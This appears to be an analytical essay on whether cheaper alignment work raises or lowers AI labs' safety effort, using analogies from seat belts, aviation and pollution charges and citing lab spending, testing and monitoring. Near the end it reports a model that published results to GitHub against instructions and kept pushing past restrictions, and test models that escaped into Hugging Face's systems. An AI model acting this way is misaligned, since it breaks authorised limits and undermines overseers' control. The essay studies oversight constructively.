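Businesses spent more on AI even as tokens became cheaper. *How token economics will change opex*, by the consultancy Bain, estimates that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while businesses used 4.5 times as many. Their total bill would therefore have been 2.25 times as large, a rebound of 350 percent. Ramp (2026), which manages corporate spending, found that its customers' monthly spending on AI quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026.

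Lower prices were only one of the things that changed, so these figures are weaker evidence of the Jevons paradox than they seem. Models also became much better at working as agents, which use far more tokens per task, and some companies ranked their employees by how many tokens they used.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of price. They tracked day-to-day changes in use when one of several companies offering the same model changed its price relative to the others. The elasticity was just above 1 in size, so a company that cut its price by 10 percent sold roughly 10 percent more tokens and earned about the same revenue. Some of those buyers had only switched from a competitor, so total use must have risen by less. The team concluded that lower prices alone were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They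 could not fully rule out other influences on price, and over several years buyers may find uses that day-to-day changes do not capture.

Bills rose anyway, partly because buyers kept moving to better models. In the same data, the price of matching the best model of 2023 fell about 1,000-fold, but the average price paid per token hardly changed. *State of AI* (2026), which examined more than 100 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responds weakly to price, although some very cheap models attracted many new uses.

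An index from the firm Silicon Data tracks the average price paid per million language model tokens, as *LLM Token Expenditure Index* (Salas) explains. *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) cited the index as proof that total spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. That widely repeated figure does not belong with this evidence, because the index doesn't measure total spending. If the index doubled, buyers were paying more for each token, probably because they had chosen more expensive models.

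By the summer of 2026, some of the heaviest users had begun to cut back. Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then reportedly capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that the top 1 percent of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. The same article reported that the price Ramp's customers paid per token fell 41 percent between March and September, partly because of discounts and partly because of businesses steering their staff towards cheaper models.

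Cheap alignment work could attract new uses, as cheap tokens did, and Anthropic's researchers already have more ideas than they can pursue. But a company that buys tokens gets the finished code or customer support itself, while much of the benefit of running another thousand tests for sabotage goes to people who will never pay the lab for them.

### Safer cars

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled out the whole benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. US law had begun to require devices such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them.

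Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to project what the death rate would have been in the following years without the new rules. The actual rate was no lower. Fewer people inside cars died than he projected, but more pedestrians did, and there were more non-fatal accidents. This is what one would expect if drivers felt better protected and took less care.

The result depends on the projection, since any other change in the late 1960s that made roads more dangerous would look like risk compensation. Peltzman found no shift from occupants' deaths to pedestrians' deaths when he compared states instead of years. Leon Robertson, a public health researcher, objected in 1977 that the totals mixed cars covered by the rules with vehicles that weren't, such as motorcycles.

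Alma Cohen and Liran Einav had a better basis for comparison in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). American states passed seat belt laws at different times, so the economists could compare states that had just passed one with states that had not. They also had data on how many people wore belts. Greater belt use reduced total deaths, and they found no significant evidence that it led to careless driving that killed pedestrians or cyclists. But it saved far fewer lives than the government's road safety agency had assumed, possibly because the most dangerous drivers are the least likely to obey a seat belt law.

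Brakes may be different from seat belts. In a 1980s experiment, a Munich taxi company fitted anti-lock brakes to part of its fleet. Those taxis had about as many accidents as the others, and observers who did not know which taxis had the new brakes noted sharper cornering in the ones that did. Drivers can feel the improvement in their brakes at every corner and use it to go faster, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash.

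Alignment techniques differ in a similar way. A technique that makes an agent reliable enough to work unsupervised is like a better brake, because the lab can immediately give the agent more freedom. A monitor that catches rare sabotage attempts is more like a seat belt, at least if the lab does not treat it as a reason to deploy something more dangerous.

It also matters whose safety improves. A driver who never worried about pedestrians has no reason to speed up when pedestrians become better protected. Likewise, a lab that ignores the harm its systems might do to others will not take more risk when a technique reduces that harm. Such a lab would also have little reason to pay for the technique, so the benefit depends on someone else providing or requiring it.

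### Racing drivers and airline passengers

The clearest evidence of risk compensation comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, because officials record every crash and drivers know exactly how well their cars protect them. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), found that drivers crashed more often as cars became safer. The extra crashes cancelled only part of the reduction in injuries. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010) also found that accidents increased after NASCAR made head and neck restraints compulsory in 2001.

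Racing drivers probably compensate for safer equipment more than ordinary drivers do, because a small gain in speed can win a race. Ordinary drivers gain little by arriving a few seconds earlier, and they face speed limits. A lab competing to release the best model is more like the racing driver. Yet safer equipment still reduced injuries on balance in NASCAR, even though drivers there have an unusually strong incentive to take risks and can respond at once. The comparison is weaker for catastrophes, because a racing driver who misjudges a risk usually survives to learn from it, and so do the other drivers.

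Safer aircraft at first led to more deaths in commercial flying, because they made mass air travel possible. If aircraft still crashed as often as the earliest ones did, hardly anyone would fly, and few people would die in crashes. Over a longer period, safety improved faster than traffic grew, so deaths fell. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

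That is a 39-fold improvement. Passenger numbers rose about 14-fold between 1970 and 2019, from roughly 300 million a year to more than 4 billion. With 14 times as many boardings, each 39 times safer, expected deaths fall by a little over 60 percent. Lower fares and higher incomes explain much of the growth in traffic, so not all of it is a response to safety.

Aviation followed the same path as the hypothetical lab with a limit on capability. Once most people who could afford to fly were willing to, further safety improvements led to little additional flying, so flying became safer.

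With AI too, growth in use can outweigh a lower failure rate, as it did for the growing firm in Tsoy's formula. If serious failures increase in proportion to use, and use grows 4.5-fold in a year, as Bain estimated for tokens, the failure rate has to fall by 78 percent to keep the number of serious failures the same.

Airlines also have advantages that labs lack. Crashes are public, independent investigators publish their causes, and passengers can avoid an airline with a bad record. A lab may learn little from its own near misses, and its rivals may never hear of them.

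### Pollution limits and pollution charges

Pollution mostly harms people other than the polluter, so a company's demand for pollution control depends on the rules it faces. Suppose a factory would emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant if it did nothing. Removing the first tonne costs $1, the second $2 and so on, because the factory starts with the easiest measures. The government could limit emissions to 60 tonnes, or it could charge $40 for every tonne emitted, in which case the factory would remove each tonne it could for less than $40. Either way, the factory removes 40 tonnes, at a total cost of about $800. Now suppose a new technique halves the cost of removing each tonne.

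| | Pollution removed | Spending on removal | Pollution emitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, under either rule | 40 tonnes | $800 | 60 tonnes |
| After, with a limit of 60 tonnes | 40 tonnes | $400 | 60 tonnes |
| After, with a charge of $40 per tonne | 80 tonnes | $1,600 | 20 tonnes |

Under the limit, the factory keeps the entire saving, as a lab with a fixed standard would. Under the charge, it removes twice as much and spends twice as much on removal, because more tonnes now cost less than the $40 charge to remove. Its total bill still falls, from $3,200 to $2,400, because it pays the charge on far fewer tonnes. If the technique became so cheap that the factory removed all 100 tonnes, any further fall in cost would save it money without increasing removal.

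Many governments issue a fixed number of pollution permits that companies can buy and sell. When pollution becomes cheaper to control, the permit price falls, but total pollution stays at the level the permits allow. If the government sets a minimum price for permits, total pollution can fall too. In the example, the new technique would lower the permit price from $40 to $20. If the government refused to sell permits for less than $30, the factory would remove 60 tonnes instead of 40.

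Sweden has charged large power and heating plants for nitrogen oxide emissions since 1992. Their emissions per unit of energy fell by roughly half over the next fifteen years, partly because operators learned cheap ways to adjust how they burned fuel. A fixed limit would have given operators little reason to keep looking once they complied.

For a lab, the closest thing to the charge is legal liability, because a lab that expects to pay for the harm it causes gains from each further reduction in risk. But the largest harms could exceed everything a lab owns, so it could not pay for them in full. The chance that a model will cause a catastrophe also can't be measured nearly as accurately as regulators can measure sulphur or nitrogen oxides at the chimney.

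### Whether regulators tighten a limit that has become cheap to meet

Cheaper pollution control can lead to less pollution under a fixed limit if the government lowers the limit as costs fall. The American acid rain programme shows how slowly this can happen. In 1990, Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit. Meeting the cap cost much less than expected, largely because railway deregulation had made it cheap to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. Plants cut emissions by more than they had to in the early years, but they saved the spare permits and used many of them later.

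*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013), by Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, reviews the programme. Evidence had grown that sulphur pollution did far more damage to health than Congress had realised, and both the costs and the benefits favoured a lower cap. But Congress had written the cap into law, and the Environmental Protection Agency had no simple way to change it. The agency tried to tighten the limits with a new rule in 2005, and a court ruled against it in 2008.

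A group of northeastern states acted faster with their carbon market, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. Power plants there switched from coal and oil to cheap natural gas, and their emissions fell far below the cap. After a scheduled review, the states cut the cap for 2014 by 45 percent, to 91 million tons. The plants had emitted about that much in 2012, so the new cap mainly prevented a return to higher emissions. The cap then fell by 2.5 percent a year.

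The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, committed governments to halving their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought the date forward to 1996. Substitutes had proved cheaper than industry had predicted, but scientists had also found that the damage to the ozone layer was worse than they had thought.

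Regulators therefore sometimes tighten limits when control becomes cheap, but other pressures usually contribute, and a scheduled review makes tightening easier. In a permit market, regulators can also see the price of permits fall. Alignment has no comparable price, so outsiders would have to rely on labs to tell them that a test had become cheaper. A lab that expected stricter requirements as a result would have a reason not to disclose it.

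## Lab disclosures: how much compute and money goes to safety

Labs publish very little about what they spend on alignment. Anthropic has published the most specific figure, estimating in September 2026 that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute during one week in July. OpenAI promised a larger share in 2023 but reportedly never delivered it. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese labs do not appear to have published a comparable figure.

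### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published the estimate on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its agents. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to slow down together. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

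For 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic estimated

compute used for safety research ÷ all compute used for AI research and development

The denominator of this fraction excludes the compute that runs Claude for customers. The numerator excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, and a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers, the programs that check for misuse. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative for these reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Training like InstructGPT's, which made a model both better behaved and more useful, would presumably not count toward the numerator.

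Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model, so the share does not measure the company's total effort on safety. Most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT, for instance, probably went to staff and raters rather than compute.

Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 takes it to be safety's share of the research compute that AI agents direct. If so, that share is about twice safety's share of Anthropic's research compute overall, which would ease the worry that agents mainly speed up capability research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead takes 12 percent to be the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven work, whatever its purpose, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety work. This second reading would better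 fit EconoTimes' report that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents.

No outsider is known to have checked the 6 percent figure, and METR's assessment did not end up covering how the company divides its compute. Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. It also expects its figures to change if labs agree to slow down.

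Some other numbers in the same release measure alignment work done rather than spending. One monitoring system checks what Anthropic's agents are about to do and can stop them. In August 2026 it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. Counts like these would be useful if Anthropic kept publishing them. If the agents did four times as much work next year and people still read 50 transcripts a week, people would be reviewing a much smaller share of the work, even with no cut in the review budget.

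### What the share comes to in money

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the filing shows that its compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of the year (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. This split does not separate safety research from capability research.

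These estimates assume that the July share also held from January to June and that a unit of compute cost the same whatever Anthropic used it for. Safety research used about $270 million of compute in those six months if research took only half of the $8.9 billion, and about $530 million if research took all of it. The true amount is probably between the two, excluding salaries, classifiers and dual-purpose work.

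Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Even at the lower amount, $270 million every six months, safety research alone would now use more than that in a year.

Safety research is still a small part of Anthropic's business. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's compute costs rose to 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If safety research used 6 percent of some part of that compute, it would have taken at most 3.5 percent of revenue.

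By these figures, about 6 of every 100 units of Anthropic's research compute go to safety and 94 to everything else. Anthropic would therefore gain little by moving compute saved on safety to its other research. If safety research needed half as much compute and Anthropic moved all the savings, its other research would have 97 units, an increase of about 3 percent. The gain was also small in Gan's reference case.

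The limit applies only to research. Running safety measures can use far more of a lab's compute than research does, so making them more efficient could free more compute. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and cofounder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. This better-known 20 percent was for research and is unrelated to the overhead described above.

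*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI gave it much less, through the ordinary compute budget, which was reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

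Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But when Leike left, he complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the sources' account. Five of them said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

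Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work as the stakes rose. They wanted much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. Kahn's account of their reply includes no figure for compute, and OpenAI is not known to have given any later accounting of the pledge.

Such an accounting would be hard to produce because the pledge had no agreed meaning. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three and the rest in the fourth. Each percentage was of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it would have later.

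The fixed base matters a great deal because OpenAI is growing so fast. Josh You estimates that its compute spending triples every year. The table is based on the assumption that its compute also tripled every year, starting from 100 units in the first year of the pledge.

| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's compute | 20 units a year, as a share | 5 units a year, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
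| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team less than 1 percent of its compute by the fourth year. The real percentages would depend on what "secured" meant, since it could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not received.

A pledge of this kind should work like a fixed budget, so if experiments became cheaper, the team would keep its compute and run more of them. The team apparently had uses for the extra capacity. It published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas. In practice, though, managers set the team's budget each quarter and could have reduced it if experiments had become cheaper. The reports describe the team losing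 out to other uses of the same chips, which could happen whatever alignment work costs. They do not suggest that managers cut its budget because experiments had become cheaper.

### Staff and testing time

There is even less information on staff, and most of it is old. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August 2024. No lab appears to publish a regular count of its safety staff.

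Some safety researchers who leave one lab join another. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who left to concentrate on safety. The field may therefore lose fewer safety researchers than OpenAI does, though OpenAI's own models could still end up less well tested.

Budgets also do not show how much time labs give to alignment. Sources told Fortune that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before the launch. If testing became twice as fast, a lab could run twice as many tests in nine days, or run the same tests and launch after four and a half. Its compute bill might be the same either way.

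Headcounts are also becoming a poorer guide to how much work a lab does. IT之家 reports that Claude "led" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. A safety team whose members each direct a dozen agents may do far more work than it did a year earlier with no change in headcount.

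### The same share of a much larger total

Anthropic has published safety's share for only one week, so outsiders can't tell whether it is rising or falling. But Josh You estimates that the company's total spending on compute quadruples every year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than the $8.9 billion bill for the previous six months, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

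With growth like that, safety's share of compute can fall steeply while the amount of safety compute rises. The next table is a hypothetical calculation, not a record of what Anthropic did. It starts with 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, and assumes research compute quadruples every year.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research compute | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
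| Safety compute if its share stays at 6% | 6 | 24 | 96 |
| Safety compute if its share halves every year | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Share that would keep safety compute at 6 units | 6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

If total compute quadruples in a year, a lab that keeps safety's share at 6 percent has four times as much safety compute, and one that halves the share still has twice as much. The second lab would appear to be cutting back if judged only by the share, but both would appear to be investing heavily if judged only by the amount.

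Which of these views is more useful depends on how much safety work the larger models need. If they need no more than before, four times the compute is a large improvement. But suppose a lab runs four times as many tests without a failure, which lets it rule out failure rates down to a quarter of the previous limit. If its models also carry out four times as many tasks, the number of failures that could still occur despite those tests is the same as before.

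Budget growth also makes it hard to detect any effect of cheaper alignment. If a lab's whole budget quadrupled in a year, and a new technique led it to spend a fifth less on safety than it otherwise would have, its safety spending would still rise 3.2-fold instead of fourfold.

### What counts as safety work

Much of what a lab does to align a model also makes the model more useful, so any figure for safety compute depends on who decides what counts as safety work, and for what purpose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want labs to be able to prove that they have slowed down by moving compute away from capability research. For this purpose, they count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer, and exclude only research with minimal benefits for capability.

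They concede that they cannot define this precisely and that there are many borderline cases. The exact line matters little for their purpose, as long as a lab cannot make large capability gains with the compute classed as safety. A strict definition helps because it leaves few places to hide capability research. But like Anthropic's, it undercounts safety work, because it leaves out everything that also serves another purpose.

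Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with invented figures for a lab that has not slowed down. Capability research takes 64 percent of its compute, other research 4 percent, and classifiers that check for misuse another 4 percent. The rest serves customers or sits idle. These figures show how much the safety share depends on the definition. The last row of the table adds the assumption that 10 of the 64 percentage points go to work that also improves safety.

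| What counts as safety | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research with minimal capability benefits | All compute | 4% |
| Research with minimal capability benefits | Research compute | 6% |
| The same research and the misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| The same research and the double-purpose work | Research compute | 21% |

Every row describes the same lab, so one lab could truthfully announce 21 percent while a rival doing identical work announced 4 percent. Anthropic's 6 percent corresponds most closely to the second row, so it isn't comparable to a figure for a lab's total compute. IT之家 reports that Anthropic describes its measures as prototypes, and that comparisons between labs still need common methods and independent checks.

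Even with a fixed definition of safety work, a cheaper technique can change whether a lab's work counts as safety or capability research. Suppose researchers replace a safety method that had no commercial value with one that also makes the model better at following instructions. The lab may use the new method more than it used the old one. But the compute now counts as capability research, so the reported safety share falls while alignment work increases.

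Labs would also have a reason to label more of their work as safety if a higher safety share won them praise or satisfied a rule, such as one of the proposed minimum shares. Dean and Larsen say the loopholes that worry them most include misclassifying capability work and using outside compute that the figures do not cover. They note that a lab could exploit these without outright lying. An auditor may be able to verify compute by counting chips and hours, but establishing what an experiment was for takes judgement.

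### The missing price

Even an accurate series of safety shares would not show how labs respond to cheaper alignment, because it would not include how much compute or money a given amount of alignment work takes. The lab in the earlier table halves its safety share in a year, from 6 percent of 100 units to 3 percent of 400, but its safety compute doubles from 6 units to 12. If a new technique also halved the compute needed for each piece of alignment work that year, the lab would do four times as much alignment work.

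Whether the lab captured the savings depends on how much it would have spent without the new technique, and nobody can observe that.

| Safety compute the lab would have used without the technique | Expected saving | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 units (the old share) | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| 12 units | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 units (the old amount) | 3 | −6 | 300% |

If the lab would have kept safety at 6 percent without the technique, it used the technique entirely to save compute and does no extra alignment work. If it would have held safety compute at 6 units, the technique caused a large backfire and quadrupled the lab's alignment work. The published figures would be the same in both cases.

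Anthropic has published some data on how much more efficient alignment training has become, but the data don't match its spending figure. For example, Kutasov and colleagues reported a 28-fold saving in training data from a technique that Anthropic now uses on its production models. An outsider would need to know how much alignment training those models received before and after the change. The spending figure is a share for one week in July 2026, months after Anthropic had adopted the techniques, and it covers all safety research rather than this kind of training alone.

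### Data that could answer the question

The regular disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would provide the spending data. A lab would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, what data it used and whether its results feed into training. The lab would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and people would sort the jobs by purpose. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with an error estimate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. An independent auditor would check the results. The lab could report them at first in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, and later in financial statements, where false figures carry heavier penalties.

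Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand a lab determined to cheat, but they argue that extra auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of a lab's compute, it is accurate enough for their purpose, since capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute in their example of a slowdown. But the error would be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share, so safety research could halve or double without being detected. Studying rebound would require a more careful classification of the small safety category, and probably a separate line for double-purpose work so that readers could include or exclude it.

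Estimating how much alignment work a lab does also requires knowing the price of that work. Statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every month, and a lab could similarly price a few standard alignment tasks, such as bringing a new model's deception rate below a set level on tests it has not seen, or auditing it for sabotage. The lab would record the compute, staff hours and agent hours that the tasks took for each new model. These records would show whether savings on old models carry over to new ones, addressing a problem Leike raised. The lab would also have to report how many such tasks it carried out, because dividing spending by price only estimates the work done.

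To separate the effect of a lower price from the effect of growth, researchers would need labs that adopted the same technique at different times. Cohen and Einav could make this kind of comparison because American states adopted seat belt laws at different times. It would be harder with labs because there are only a few and they copy each other quickly. A technique that one lab kept secret for a year would give a cleaner result, but outsiders would learn of it only afterwards, and only if the lab had kept the records.

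The series would also have to run for several years. Fortnightly figures would show cuts to a safety team's compute within weeks, but if a lab responded to cheaper alignment by building a riskier system, the evidence might not appear until one or two models later. That evidence would come from audits and accident reports, not from the compute accounts.

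## Case histories: what labs did when a safety measure became cheaper

No lab has published records that combine all of this, but outsiders can partly reconstruct what happened with a few safety measures. Automated tests and misuse classifiers both became cheaper, and company statements and press reports show some of what the labs did next. OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents is a useful comparison because the company greatly expanded the monitoring while it was still expensive.

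### Automated testing and OpenAI's shorter test periods

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but by April 2025 they sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests.

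If automation explains the whole change, OpenAI ran the same tests in one week instead of 26 and used the time saved to release its models sooner. The amount of alignment work would then be unchanged, as it is for a lab with a fixed standard, and the time-to-deployment tax would have almost disappeared.

For that to be true, testing must have become about 26 times as fast with no loss of quality. But *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times's eight sources said the tests had become less thorough, and that OpenAI was giving them fewer resources as well as less time. According to City AM, some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with making biological weapons. *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, from Windows Central, adds that outside groups also had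 "just days" to run tests. Automating OpenAI's own tests saves no time for an outside specialist who needs weeks to learn what a new model can do.

Competition is the other obvious explanation, since OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's staff reportedly had only nine days to test GPT-4o in 2024, so much of the cut seems to have happened by then. Some of it may also have been reasonable, because a small update to an existing model needs less testing than a new model like GPT-4 did. Most likely, OpenAI wanted short test periods because of competition, and automation made them easier to defend. But the sources were anonymous and nobody has published a count of the tests before and after, so we can only guess how much each contributed.

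By September 2026 OpenAI was running many kinds of alignment test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, has 23 pages on alignment and another 28 on how well monitors can tell what the model is doing. The alignment tests cover whether Astra obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users about its code, how it behaves in realistic work settings, and whether it games its evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research contributed their own evaluations. OpenAI also tried to forecast Astra's misbehaviour by simulating its use inside the company. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also listed adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

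Automation probably made it possible to run so many tests. If so, labs did put some of the savings into more alignment work. But the number of different tests does not measure how much time testers had or how deeply they looked, and a lab's existing tests can miss what is new about a model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a 2026 case involving a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The company let some staff use the model after existing evaluations had raised no concerns about unauthorised actions, but it then took actions nobody had authorised. In one case it was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, and it also published them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models had given up.

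OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged the missed cases to be minor and restored limited access.

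Running the old tests a thousand more times would probably not have found these failures, because OpenAI had designed them for models that worked for shorter periods. Automation makes tests cheaper to repeat, but someone still has to think of new ones, and in this case OpenAI learned what to test only by letting people use the model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for a checkpoint much earlier than release. Labs would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power. If labs adopt the practice, the length of the final test period will become a poorer guide to how much testing a model has had.

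### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

The price of misuse classifiers is easier to track. These programs check users' requests and the model's answers, and block exchanges that could, for example, help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Running them costs the lab money every time someone uses the model, and customers go without an answer when a classifier blocks a harmless request.

Anthropic's prototype of its constitutional classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but it was expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) was more practical, raising compute costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, *Next generation constitutional classifiers* introduced a successor that was harder to break, refused far fewer harmless requests and added about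 1 percent to compute costs.

Most of the saving comes from two ideas. The first is to reuse work that the main model has already done. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that having a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screen a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added about 25 percent to the cost of running the larger model. A classifier that read the larger model's internal calculations could do a similar job with little extra compute, because the model already performs them. The second idea is to screen in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier that uses very little compute checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The paper reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with an intermediate design, which used more compute than the 2025 version. Compared with the 2025 version,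 the reduction is about 24-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues say that cost had limited the deployment of earlier classifiers, so one would expect Anthropic to use the cheaper version more widely. It could protect more of its models, cover more kinds of misuse or screen a larger share of its traffic. Anthropic does not appear to have published figures on any of these from before and after the cost fell, so it is unclear whether coverage widened.

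Anthropic would have kept most of the savings even if it had greatly increased coverage. Suppose that serving customers takes 1,000 units of compute and that Anthropic at first screened 30 percent (a made-up figure) of their traffic.

| Classifier | Share of traffic screened | Compute used by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 version | 30% | 71 |
| 2026 version | 30% | 3 |
| 2026 version | 100% | 10 |

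Extending the new classifier to all traffic more than triples the coverage but uses up only about 10 percent of the expected saving. Coverage can't go beyond that, because a lab can't screen more than all of its traffic. If traffic quadrupled every year, the classifier would use more than the original 71 units within two years, but the cause would be business growth rather than the lower price.

A lab can also use the saved compute to improve the classifier, by giving the second stage a larger model or having it examine more exchanges. There is no obvious limit to how much compute a lab could use this way. But something other than compute may limit a classifier's quality, as Anthropic discovered later in 2026 when it judged its classifiers inadequate for its next models.

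### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's monitoring suggests that outside testing can lead a lab to do more safety work even when the work has not become cheap. METR and Redwood Research sent two researchers to test OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. According to METR, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began. By the end of October, it monitored every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which small programs first read a model's internal activity, followed by AI reviewers and investigators, and then people.

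The main change in between was new evidence of danger. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Constantin reported that on 7 August, internal tests suggested Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both events as signs of growing risk.

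The monitoring took a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated that it needed 20 percent as much compute as the monitored models themselves, not 20 percent of the company's total, and the figure varied a lot between tasks, according to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026). At that point the system covered all reinforcement learning and testing in which models of OpenAI's Sol class or above used tools, and it was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If the monitored models accounted for 30 percent of OpenAI's research compute, monitoring them would take another 6 percent, the same share that all safety research took at Anthropic.

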